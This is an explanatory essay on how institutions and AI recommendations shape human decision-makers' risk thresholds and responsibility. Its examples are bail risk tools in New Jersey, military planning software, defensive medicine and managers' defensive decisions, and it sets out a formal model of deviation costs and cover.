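# Risk tolerance and final human responsibility when AI proposes the options

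## What it means for an AI to propose and a person to decide

In AI-assisted decision-making, a system produces a prediction, a recommendation or a list of possible actions, and a person makes the final choice and answers for it. Courts, hospitals, banks and armed forces make some decisions this way. The law sometimes requires that a person decide. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024), an overview of decision support in organisations, gives the example of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which grants people a right not to be subject to algorithmic decisions on important aspects of their lives.

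A bail hearing in New Jersey is a simple example of this arrangement. After an arrest, a judge has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Before the hearing, a court officer completes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that turns nine facts about the defendant's age, charges and record into two scores from one to six (for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime) and a flag for the risk of violence. Staff combine the scores with the charges to produce a recommendation, such as "Release with PML 1", which means release with a monthly monitoring call, or "No Release Recommended", and the judge then decides what to do. In *Myth v. Fact* (2023), a brochure responding to the complaint that an algorithm has replaced judges, the New Jersey Judiciary insists that only a judge can determine whether a defendant is released before trial and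 on what conditions.

Whether the PSA counts as AI is debatable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, find that most of the risk tools courts use are old-fashioned statistical models, and that the PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression with the results rounded to whole numbers. But researchers have studied these tools for years, and newer systems inherit the same division of labour, in which the software proposes and an official decides and signs the decision.

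### The six steps of a decision

The judge's choice is the fifth of six steps: framing the problem, generating the options, scoring them, presenting them, choosing one, and reviewing the outcome. In New Jersey, several parties share these steps. The main documents are the New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), the rulebook that turns scores and charges into a recommendation, and the US District Court for the District of New Jersey's summary of the bail law in *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (2019).

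| Step | In a New Jersey bail case | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | Which are the least restrictive conditions that will secure appearance in court, public safety and an unobstructed case? | The legislature |
| Generating options | Six outcomes, from release on the defendant's own promise to no release | The state judiciary's leadership |
| Scoring | PSA scores, then adjustments for the charge | The foundation that built the PSA, the judiciary's leadership and, for some gun charges, the legislature |
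| Presenting | A recommendation with a colour, from green to red | The judiciary's leadership |
| Choosing | Release, conditions or detention | The judge |
| Reviewing | Public reports on new crime, court appearances and the PSA's performance | Court administrators |

The judge's formal authority covers one row of the table. The judge can partly revisit the others, for instance by weighing a juvenile record or the strength of the evidence, which are not part of the PSA. But the judge did not pick the nine factors or the cut-offs, and cannot detain anyone unless a prosecutor asks for it.

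Presentation has already caused trouble, though it sounds like the least important of the six. At first New Jersey's recommendation for the highest-risk defendants was detention or release on stringent conditions. Administrators had meant detention as the preferred option and strict release as the fallback, and they had to explain this in a memorandum of March 2017. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017) considered a case in which the trial court had not seen that memorandum when it refused to detain a defendant. Nobody can say whether clearer wording would have changed the ruling. The PSA's backers, in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, ask courts to avoid orange and red because these colours can needlessly alarm decision-makers, and to leave recommendations of detention out of the table. New Jersey's table of November 2024 still has both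 the colours and the detention recommendations.

All of this applies outside courts too. Meyer sorts the human decisions around any such system into three groups: which decisions to support, how to produce the output, and how to use it. An article in E-International Relations (2022) makes a similar point about military command, where a decision is the output of a process and an AI system inside that process changes it before the commander gets involved. The person who signs usually joins late in the process, although a doctor who orders a test, or a commander who sets the planning staff its task, has framed the question as well as acting on the answer.

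Even the fifth step can involve little judgment. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If that is right, whoever adds one conspicuous cue may have a lot of influence over a choice that formally belongs to the judge. The paper also gives a practical case for letting the judge *override* the recommendation, that is, make a final decision that departs from it, because the data may contain an error or the case may have an unusual feature that makes the rule unreliable.

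### Four kinds of output

How much the person has left to do depends on what the system delivers.

A *prediction* gives a likelihood but doesn't recommend an action. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, mentions algorithms in mental health care that estimate how likely patients are to harm themselves or others. The clinician still has to decide how much danger justifies admitting a patient to the hospital.

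A *recommendation*, such as "No Release Recommended", names the action, so it already contains somebody's answer to the question the clinician had to settle alone. Recommendations can change decisions even when the predictions stay the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

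An *option set* is the list of possible actions that the decision-maker sees. In July 2026 the US Army Research Laboratory took an experimental planning system, COA-GPT, to an exercise at Fort Irwin in California. The system uses generative AI to produce and compare courses of action (the military term for candidate plans) and is meant to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), a release from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Officers still choose among the plans on the screen, but they may never learn of a plan that the software did not draft. Outsiders have difficulty judging how good such systems are because most of the details are secret, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026).

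Lastly, a system may take *an action that proceeds unless a person vetoes it*. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call this having a human "on the loop", where the person monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong. One of their examples is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes to a person only the cases it cannot handle. A human "in the loop" instead takes an active part in decisions as they happen.

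Software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, are moving towards the same arrangement. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes how US Army Cyber Command has been building a workforce of these agents since April 2026 for network analysis and similar jobs. For each task, staff ask whether to let the agent do it alone or have a human check. A governance board decides. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) quotes the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, as saying in October that all work still had a human in the loop. The command is therefore preparing for veto arrangements but does not yet use them.

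The effect of ignoring an AI's recommendations depends on whether the person has to make the decision or holds a veto over it. A judge who never looks at the recommendation still has to issue a ruling, while a supervisor who never uses or reviews anything under a veto has in effect approved everything.

### How likely harm is, and how much likelihood to accept

A judge who releases a defendant has formed a belief about how likely the defendant is to commit a crime or fail to appear, and has separately decided that this likelihood is acceptable. The second judgment depends on the judge's *risk tolerance*, which is how high a chance of a bad outcome a decision-maker accepts in return for a given benefit. A *risk threshold* expresses that tolerance as a number, the probability of a bad outcome above which the decision-maker switches from the risky action to the safe one.

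A judge detains a defendant when the estimated chance of a new crime is above the judge's threshold, and releases the defendant when it is below. Two judges hearing the same case may rule differently because their thresholds differ. If both estimate the chance at 20%, judge A, with a threshold of 15%, detains, and judge B, with a threshold of 30%, releases. They may also rule differently because their estimates differ. If both have a threshold of 25%, but A estimates the chance at 30% and B at 20%, A again detains and B releases. Someone who sees only the rulings cannot tell the two situations apart. The difference matters because better data might settle a disagreement over the estimate but would not settle one over the threshold.

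Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate prediction from decision in their notation. The machine's prediction is *f*(*X*), a function of recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for informative factors missing from the data (their examples are remorse and a gang tattoo) and *ε* for noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The decision *D* comes after the prediction and can also reflect aims such as deterrence or retribution.

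The usual measure of a tool's quality is the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes how well the tool separates people who will offend from those who will not across all possible thresholds; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. The AUC measures only the quality of the prediction, so even a high value cannot settle whether a court should consider a 20% or 45% risk too high. Lowering the threshold flags more people who would not offend, while raising it misses more who would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that choosing between these errors is a normative matter, not an empirical one.

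A recommendation can hide whether someone has changed the estimate of risk or the tolerance for it. Since 2022, according to a directive of the New Jersey Judiciary (2022), state law has required court staff to recommend no release for defendants who face certain gun charges, and under the current framework they must do so whatever the PSA scores are. This rule could reflect a lower tolerance for gun crime, or a belief that the PSA underestimates the risk. The New Jersey Attorney General's Office argued that the PSA undervalued the danger in firearms cases when it requested automatic recommendations of this sort in a letter asking for bail reform changes. A judge who reads "No Release Recommended" cannot tell from those words how much each reason contributed.

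### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has at least three meanings here. A person is *causally responsible* for an outcome to the extent that their own contribution determined it. They are *morally responsible* if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it, which usually requires both control and knowledge, though philosophers dispute how much of each. They are *legally liable* if they must answer for harm in law, whether or not they are morally responsible.

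The three were separate in the *Rodgers* case. In April 2017 the New Jersey State Police arrested Jules Black on a charge of being a felon in possession of a firearm. He was released the next day, and a later lawsuit alleged that a low PSA score was the reason. Three days after his release, according to the complaint, he murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26. Rodgers's mother sued the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had developed the PSA, and argued among other things that the tool was defective because it did not count firearm possession as a risk factor.

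If the allegations are true, Black is the first person to blame for the killing, but causal responsibility for the release is spread widely. The foundation chose the factors, officials wrote the table, and a judge made the order; a different choice by any of them might have kept Black in jail. Moral responsibility for the release is narrower, and the obvious candidate is the judge, who had what the District Court called "complete discretion" to reject the recommendation. It is less clear how much the judge could have known. The judge could have read the gun charge, but someone who saw only the final score might not have noticed the omission in it.

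The District Court dismissed the claim against the foundation, ruling that the PSA is information and guidance and so not a "product" under the state's product liability law. It added that the judge's discretion prevented a finding of proximate cause, the legal requirement that a cause be close enough to the harm to count. The federal appeals court affirmed in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) on the first ground, without addressing the second. Neither opinion mentions the judge as a defendant. The designers of the score were therefore not liable under this law, although the score likely contributed to the release. On the District Court's alternative reasoning, the judge's formal authority was part of what protected them.

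That reasoning assumes that the person judging an AI's proposal actually evaluates it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a system that screens retinal images for diabetic eye disease, and they recommend that a physician compare its findings with the patient's reports and a physical examination. A physician who confirms the diagnosis because the software flagged the image, even though the examination points the other way, shows automation bias. Agreeing with the software is not in itself automation bias, since it can be sensible to defer to a tool that is usually right. People do not always defer, but ignoring every recommendation may take as little thought as approving them all. Meyer cites a review in which clinicians used the available decision support in only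 34.2% of the events where they could have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges frequently override risk tools, which have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

This division of roles raises two questions. The first is how an institution's attitude to risk affects the way its people use options that an AI has produced. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who consider and use risk scores in light of bureaucratic, legal and political demands on their courts, so a score may affect what a judge expects to answer for as well as what the judge believes about the defendant. The second is which designs give the person who signs off on a decision enough control and knowledge at the moment of choice to deserve the blame that comes with signing.

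## How institutions set the risk a decision-maker will accept

A judge at a bail hearing can mistakenly detain a defendant who would have committed no crime and appeared in court, with a loss of *c*₁, or mistakenly release one who then commits a crime or misses court, with a loss of *c*₂. These two losses determine the judge's risk threshold.

Let *p* be the chance of harm if the judge releases the defendant, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *c*₂, and detaining has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. Release is at least as good as detention when

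*p* × *c*₂ ≤ (1 − *p*) × *c*₁, which is the same as *p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses this threshold as the baseline for a model of how people respond to algorithmic advice. If wrongly playing safe has a loss of 1 and wrongly taking the risk has a loss of 4, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At 20%, both options have an expected loss of 0.8. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so a court that considers both mistakes twice as bad as another court does should use the same threshold.

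The threshold depends on the assumption that correct decisions cost nothing. Jailing a defendant who would have offended is still expensive and disruptive. If detention costs 1 in every case, release is better whenever 4*p* is at most 1, so the threshold rises to 25%. The costs also vary between defendants. In *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020), they depend on factors such as the alleged crime and the length of detention, and the figures come from a cost-benefit analysis of pretrial detention in the US. A court may therefore have good reason to use different thresholds for different defendants.

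### When personal costs differ from the organisation's

The formula gives the right threshold for whoever's losses go into it. Suppose the court assigns a loss of 1 to an unnecessary detention and 4 to a release that goes wrong, so its threshold is 20%. Suppose also that a release that goes wrong brings the judge hostile press coverage, so the judge assigns it a loss of 9 and has a threshold of 10%. The court and the judge agree about defendants below 10% and above 20%, but disagree about those in between. For a defendant at 15%, the court's expected loss is 0.6 from releasing and 0.85 from detaining, so the court should want a release. The judge's expected loss from releasing is 1.35, so the judge detains.

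If the judge knows that release would be better for the court but detains anyway, this is a *defensive decision*, meaning the choice of an option one believes is worse for the organisation in order to protect oneself from blame. The threshold for detention falls further if the judge feels less of the loss from needless detention. With personal losses of 0.5 for needless detention and 9 for a mistaken release, it is about 5%.

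The personal consequences of the two mistakes are often unequal in this way because one mistake is much easier to see. A detained defendant cannot commit a crime while on release, so the recorded misconduct of detained people is zero by construction, as *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) notes in a study of bail in New York City. A harmless person who was detained therefore leaves the same record as someone whose detention prevented a murder. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) explains that researchers face the same gap when they evaluate new bail rules, because the data do not show what a person the judge detained would have done if released.

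When a release goes wrong, people can identify the victim, the date and the official who signed it. In January 2025 a magistrate in Charlotte, North Carolina, released a man whom police had arrested for misusing the 911 emergency line. In August police charged him with murdering Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old passenger on the city's light rail. The Washington Examiner's *Judge who released Charlotte light rail killer has history of addiction activism* examined the magistrate's past. Its headline treats the man's guilt as settled, though police had only charged him. The release was within state law, according to The Dallas Express.

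The outcome alone does not show that the magistrate misjudged the risk. A court that follows a 20% threshold perfectly will release people whose risk is 19%, and about one in five of them will do harm. If each of these cases damages a judge's career, judges will learn to use a lower threshold than the court's.

Researchers can partly detect needless detention by comparing judges. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* considers what would happen if the strictest 90% of New York judges matched the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Such comparisons can put bounds on how many detained people would have offended if released. But no individual detainee can use the result to prove that he would not have offended, so it does little to make a judge answer for a particular case.

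Judges must also have some reason to avoid needless detention, since a judge with no such reason would have a risk threshold of zero and release nobody. Conscience, full jails and the presumption of innocence are plausible reasons, and they presumably matter more to some judges than to others. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) models this variation by giving each judge a separate threshold.

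### Defensive medicine

Doctors face a similar imbalance. A scan that finds nothing reassures the patient and rarely leads to a complaint, while a missed tumour can lead to a lawsuit. Defensive medicine is care that doctors provide or refuse mainly to protect themselves, for example by ordering unneeded tests or avoiding high-risk patients. Doctors also fear consequences other than lawsuits. Baungaard, Skovvang and colleagues (2022), in *How defensive medicine is defined in European medical literature*, note that the term is common in Europe even though most countries there have no-fault malpractice systems.

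Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, measured the behaviour directly by linking health insurance claims to malpractice lawsuits in a Chinese city. After a lawsuit, doctors rejected more high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more diagnostic tests and traditional Chinese medicine, and their patients did no better. The effect spread to departments the suit did not name, and it disappeared within ten weeks. Fang and colleagues think fear explains this better than money does, because doctors reacted about equally whether their hospital won or lost, and far more strongly after a nonfatal assault on a colleague. In the formula, *c*₂ rose and then fell back, although the patients had not changed.

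The effect on patients is less certain. *Fear and Risk Perception* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025), apparently an earlier version of the same paper, reported that patient outcomes got worse and that doctors returned to normal in eight weeks.

Kim and Li (2024) studied MRI scans in China and found that after a lawsuit a smaller share of scans came back positive, because the number of negative scans rose. A lower threshold for ordering scans should have this effect, since the additional patients are less likely to be ill. According to the brief from HKUST IEMS, the Hong Kong institute that published the work, negative scans rose by 80.9% at hospitals that lost their case and did not change significantly at hospitals that won. This is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that the verdict made little difference. Some of the disagreement may arise because Kim and Li looked at one kind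 of test, while Fang and colleagues looked at a wide range of care. It is still unclear how much of the reaction is due to fear and how much to money.

American evidence is also mixed on whether doctors respond to the law or to their impression of it. I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013) describes a study in which doctors who worried more about lawsuits ordered more tests for some complaints, but objective measures of their state's liability risk had no consistent relationship with testing. However, a later study of heart disease, reported by Cardiovascular Business, found fewer invasive tests and procedures in states that had capped malpractice damages. The researchers, led by Steven Farmer, concluded that doctors with a lower malpractice risk "tolerate greater clinical uncertainty", meaning that their threshold is higher. Doctors'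 fear of lawsuits also has some basis, since research led by Anupam Jena, reported in Harvard Medical School's *defensive medicine may lower malpractice risks*, suggests that extra tests and procedures do ward off lawsuits.

Surveys of doctors give much higher figures but are less informative. In an Egyptian survey, *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*, 323 of 340 doctors (95%) reported at least one defensive practice during their careers. That total includes any doctor who reported even a single unnecessary referral, however long ago.

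### Defensive decisions among managers

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), surveyed managers in a large German public administration about how often they made defensive decisions. The administration had six levels of management. The head of its leadership academy emailed an invitation to the head of each section and asked them to forward it to the managers below, and so on down the ranks. Some managers probably did not pass it on. The researchers estimated that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of about 20,000 managers, and 950 took part. After reading a definition of a defensive decision, each manager stated how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a "defensive component".

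The average was 2.5. About 80% of the managers admitted to at least one, and 17% to five or more.

Of the managers' examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% were about giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior member of staff despite being fairly confident that this would do serious damage, and reported that it had stalled some services for 16 months. Another gave a job to an internal candidate over a better-qualified external one because of pressure from above. Few of the managers mentioned legal consequences. People can therefore make defensive decisions to avoid something as minor as an awkward conversation, if somebody else bears the organisation's loss.

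Managers also made fewer defensive decisions if they worked in teams that looked for the causes of a failure instead of a culprit (a correlation of −0.31), or if they felt able to speak up to their superiors (−0.15). These correlations are modest, and the two factors, together with job satisfaction, age, rank and several others, explained about 13% of the variation between managers.

These results are hard to interpret because they rely on self-reports. The same people rated their teams and counted their own defensive decisions, so a disgruntled manager might give gloomy answers to both questions, although Artinger and colleagues checked for a single factor behind all the answers and did not find a strong one. They acknowledge that only an experiment could establish causation. They also consider 2.5 a conservative estimate, since people tend to under-report bad behaviour and managers with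 something to hide may not have forwarded the invitation. This is plausible but not certain. The question began by stating that such decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged people to count doubtful cases. A decision with a defensive "component" also need not have been defensive overall. Finally, Artinger and colleagues write that defensive decisions become rarer with experience and more common with age, but the coefficients in their regression table have the opposite signs.

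*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) also reports an experiment with 315 managers in a large organisation. The managers read workplace scenarios that differed in psychological safety (a shared belief that people can take risks in the team without embarrassment or punishment) and in authentic leadership (roughly, a boss who is honest, fair and consistent). Defensive decisions increased when both were low. An authentic leader made up for a lack of psychological safety, but had no further effect where people already felt safe. *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (Tran, Nandula and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the study, reports about 18% defensive choices when both were low and 12% when only psychological safety was low. Neither factor had a significant effect alone. Scenarios help isolate a cause, but the managers were rating how likely they would be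 to choose an option, with no job or colleague at stake.

Tran and colleagues also estimated that the opportunities forgone through defensive decisions were worth 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue. This estimate depends on what managers believe about themselves and each other. Participants described 20% of their own most important decisions as defensive but guessed 34% for their co-workers, and they valued a defensive choice at about 70% of the best one. If the loss is the share of defensive decisions multiplied by the value lost in each, the guess about co-workers gives roughly 10% and the self-reports give 6%. Either would be a large loss, but neither comes from comparing actual results.

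### Incentives to take too much risk

Personal incentives can also push the threshold up. If making a bad loan costs a bank four times as much as refusing a good one, the bank should accept a default risk of up to 20%. A loan officer earns a bonus for each loan and expects to have moved on before the defaults arrive. If the two errors cost the officer the same amount, the officer will approve loans with a default risk of up to 50%. Pressure for speed can have the same effect. A caseworker whose manager counts closed files looks less productive with every extra check, while the errors that the check would have caught may surface years later in another department.

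The threat of dismissal can push employees to take risks, just as a bonus can. Tran and colleagues mention staff at the US bank Wells Fargo, who created fake accounts because they feared losing their jobs if they missed sales targets.

Sometimes the risky option is also the defensive one. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, recount that before the financial crisis of 2008 quite a few analysts understood that they were holding toxic securities. Selling would have been better for their employers. But if they had sold and the bubble had not burst, they would have been wrong alone, so they did what everyone else was doing. Defensive decision-making therefore differs from risk aversion, because people are protecting themselves against blame, and a mistake that everyone makes attracts less of it. Artinger and colleagues give the example of managers who hire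 consultants after making up their minds, so that they have a scapegoat if the plan fails. An AI recommendation might serve the same purpose.

### Written limits and higher ranks

Institutions can try to set the threshold instead of leaving it to these pressures. Banks do this with a *risk appetite statement*, in which the board sets out how much risk of each kind the bank is willing to take to meet its goals. Managers then turn the statement into limits, such as a cap on lending to property developers or on a trading desk's losses. New Jersey also settles in advance how certain gun charges should be handled, by requiring court staff to recommend against release, though its rule doesn't specify a probability.

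A written risk limit can bring the consequences a decision-maker faces closer to those the organisation faces. A loan officer whose borrower defaults can point out that the risk was 15% and the limit was 20%. This works only if the officer's superiors accept that answer after the money is lost. Artinger and colleagues similarly propose rewarding people for how well they make a decision rather than for its outcome, because the outcome is partly luck.

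Most such limits are ceilings, however, and an officer who refuses every loan with a risk above 5% will never breach one. To restrain defensive caution, an institution needs something like a minimum or a target, such as the hypothetical quota for New York's stricter judges. A gentler approach is to make the riskier option easier to choose. From 2016, New York City encouraged judges to release some defendants under supervision instead of requiring bail, but left the decision to the judges.

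Institutions also reserve riskier decisions for senior people. A branch manager may approve small loans while a committee decides on large ones, and armed forces keep some decisions for senior commanders. After the killing in Charlotte, The Dallas Express reported that a new Texas law would have barred a magistrate without practical experience from making that release. The idea is that senior people have better judgment, see more of the organisation's costs and can survive more blame. In the German survey, managers at all six levels reported defensive decisions and rank made no significant difference, which gives some reason to doubt the last two assumptions.

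Stricter controls can make things worse, because officials can avoid issuing an improper tender by issuing none at all. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis study Italian officials who delay or do nothing because they fear the personal consequences of a decision. They look for evidence in the liability insurance that officials can buy, and in whether the timing of public works tenders is related to how actively the Court of Auditors intervenes.

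### Telling legitimate caution from self-protection

A low threshold can reflect sound judgment rather than cowardice. If missing a tumour is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and a doctor is right to scan patients with a 2% risk even though 98 of every 100 scans find nothing. Caution is legitimate policy when it reflects how bad both mistakes are for everyone affected, and when the people entitled to make that judgment have accepted the result. It is self-protection when the decision-maker believes another option is better but avoids it for fear of blame. An outsider cannot see that belief, and a doctor may have both motives for ordering the same scan.

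Removing personal consequences entirely would not solve the problem, because a doctor who lost nothing by missing a tumour might take too many risks. One purpose of malpractice law is to make doctors feel some of the patient's loss, but it is difficult to get the ratio right.

An outsider can look for cases where the decision-maker's personal stakes change but the risk to the patient or the public does not. The US military provides one, because active-duty personnel cannot sue military hospitals for malpractice but their dependents can. Researchers compared the two groups' care in military hospitals and again in civilian hospitals, which helps separate the effect of liability from differences in health between soldiers and their families. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, according to Healthcare Dive. If the extra care had been sound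 caution, patients should have done worse without it, although a study can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

Timing is another clue, because the doctors in Fang and colleagues' study became more cautious after a lawsuit and relaxed within ten weeks, and it is hard to think of a medical reason that would come and go so quickly. Kim and Li's measure, the share of scans that come back positive, is useful because a hospital can calculate it from its own records. A falling share indicates that the threshold has dropped, but not that it is now too low, since the old threshold may have been too high.

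These tests can also mislead when something other than blame affects the decision. *Defensive Medicine*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that many supposedly defensive practices are sound medical caution, and that payment for ordering medical tests explains much of the rest better than fear of lawsuits does. A doctor paid for each scan has a personal reason to order it even if nobody sues.

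This may be part of why estimates of the total cost differ so much. Artinger and colleagues cite 30% of US health spending, from a Jackson Healthcare paper based on doctors' own views, while Marx-Fleck and colleagues cite an academic estimate of 2–3%. The evidence from behaviour is closer to the lower figure. Jonathan Gruber, one of the economists behind the military study, says in HealthExec's *Can a fear of lawsuits lead providers to more ‘intense’ care?* that defensive medicine exists but does not explain a large share of US health costs.

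## How AI advice changes the personal cost of being wrong

A judge who fears hostile press coverage detains some defendants whom the court would want to release. An AI recommendation can strengthen or weaken that fear, because anyone who investigates a mistake can compare the judge's order with the recommendation. A judge who released someone against a recommendation to detain has more to explain than if there had been no recommendation, while a judge who followed a recommendation to release can cite it in their defense.

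Advice can therefore change the consequences of an error, beliefs about how likely the error is, and which considerations get attention. Suppose a judge who detains defendants above a 20% risk threshold puts one defendant's risk at 25%, but releases him after reading a recommendation to do so. The judge may have taken the recommendation as evidence and lowered the estimate to 15%. The estimate may instead have stayed at 25% while the threshold rose to 33%, because release now looked less dangerous for the judge's career. Or the form may have mentioned the defendant's job, which made the judge think harder about what jail would do to him. The court record would look the same in all three cases.

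The difference matters for improving decisions. If advice works only through beliefs, a more accurate tool should lead to better decisions. If it works by changing the personal consequences of being wrong, a tool that gives the judge no new information still changes who goes to jail. And if it works through attention, a court's policy can shift without anyone choosing to change it. Advice can direct attention without naming an action. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* gives the example of a hospital algorithm that prompts a doctor to look at a patient whose vital signs are getting worse, and contrasts it with one that supplies a diagnosis and a treatment.

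### Deviation cost and cover

McLaughlin and Spiess model what happens when advice changes the loss from a wrong decision. They start from the threshold *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂), where *c*₁ is the loss from wrongly playing safe and *c*₂ the loss from wrongly taking the risk. In their model, the designer of a tool first fixes a rule for when it recommends the safe action (detention, in the bail example) or the risky one (release). The tool then draws on a large database of past defendants, while the judge hears this defendant answer questions in court, so each has information the other lacks. The judge sees the recommendation, decides, and then learns the outcome.

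The designer and the judge agree on how bad the two mistakes are, but the judge suffers an extra loss, the *deviation cost*, from a mistake that goes against the recommendation. This loss is *D*₁ if the judge detains a harmless defendant whom the tool recommended releasing, and *D*₂ if the judge releases a defendant whom the tool recommended detaining and who then commits a crime.

After a recommendation to release, a needless detention costs the judge *c*₁ + *D*₁ instead of *c*₁. If *p* is the judge's estimate of the risk, the judge releases if

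*p* ≤ (*c*₁ + *D*₁) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *D*₁).

After a recommendation to detain, the extra cost falls on the other mistake, and the judge releases if

*p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *D*₂).

With losses of 1 and 4, the threshold is 20% without a recommendation. A recommendation to release raises it to 2/6, or 33%, if *D*₁ is 1. A recommendation to detain lowers it from 20% to 1/10, or 10%, if *D*₂ is 5.

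*Cover* is a reduction in blame for an error made while following a recommendation. It can move the threshold just as far without any deviation cost. If a recommendation to release halves the judge's loss when a release goes wrong, *c*₂ falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), which is again 33%.

| What the judge faces | Personal loss from a needless detention | Personal loss from a release that goes wrong | Threshold |
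| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recommendation | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| "Release", with a deviation cost of 1 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| "Release", with cover that halves the loss | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| "Detain", with a deviation cost of 5 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

For any deviation cost after a recommendation to release, some amount of cover gives the same threshold, so a record of the judge's choices cannot distinguish the two. The judge's attitude to the tool might, because cover leaves the judge safer than before the tool arrived, which is a reason to welcome it, while a deviation cost leaves the judge more exposed. It also helps to know which mistakes people can see. Nobody learns that a particular detained defendant was harmless, so it is hard to punish a judge for detaining him against advice, and *D*₁ is probably small in bail cases. If judges nevertheless release more people when a tool recommends it, cover is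 the more likely explanation.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect deviation costs, one of which is institutional. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the screening algorithm approved the candidate. Albright quotes a school therapist on overriding a warning about a patient: "you're just going to let them go?" These examples don't establish whether courts and employers actually punish overrides more harshly.

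The other reason is psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and they may judge both against what would have happened had they followed the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if losses count λ times as much as gains, the judge behaves as if *D*₁ were (λ − 1) × *c*₁ and *D*₂ were (λ − 1) × *c*₂. With λ = 2, the thresholds in the example are 33% and 11%. Doctors might therefore be reluctant to override a recommendation even in a hospital that never punished anyone for doing so.

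Overriding a recommendation can also have a cost that does not depend on the outcome, such as filling in a form. If *d* is that cost, the threshold after a recommendation to release is (*c*₁ + *d*) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂), capped at 100%. A *d* of 1 raises the threshold from 20% to 40%. With a *d* of 4, the judge would release even a defendant who was certain to offend, because the paperwork would be at least as bad as the mistake. A deviation cost never has this effect, because a judge who is certain of the right answer doesn't expect to make an error.

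### Lost knowledge and the case for withholding advice

Suppose the tool recommends detention because a defendant has missed several court dates. At the hearing, the judge learns that he was in hospital on those dates, information the tool lacked, and lowers the estimate of his risk from 30% to 15%. This is below the court's threshold of 20%, so the court would now want him released. But a deviation cost of 5 has lowered the judge's own threshold to 10%, so the judge detains him despite the new information.

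This is why, in the model, deviation costs can only worsen the court's results. They matter most in difficult cases, where either choice could easily be wrong. As they grow very large, the judge departs from the recommendation only when certain of the right answer.

The harm may still be smaller than the benefit of the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess use an example in which the judge and the tool each receive one of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends if the numbers add up to at least 1. With losses of 1 and 4, a judge who works alone has an expected loss of 0.40 per case. If the tool recommends detention whenever its number is above one half, and the judge has no deviation costs, the expected loss falls to 0.20. Deviation costs of 1 and 5 raise it only to about 0.22, so most of the benefit remains. But in this example the tool's information is as good as the judge's.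 If the tool had no useful information, its recommendations would only move the threshold to 33% or 10%, and the court would do better without it.

A designer can adjust the tool to account for deviation costs. McLaughlin and Spiess find that if judges are too reluctant to override recommendations to detain, the tool should generally recommend detention less often, even in some cases where detention is the best guess from its own data.

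The designer can also let the tool withhold a recommendation. In the example with the two numbers, the best policy without deviation costs is to recommend release for the lowest third of the tool's numbers, detention for the highest third, and make no recommendation in between. This gives the judge more information than a choice between two recommendations, because the lack of a recommendation shows that the case is in the middle. It also leaves the judge free to use private knowledge in those cases. With deviation costs on the "detain" side, the middle band moves up, so fewer defendants get a recommendation to detain.

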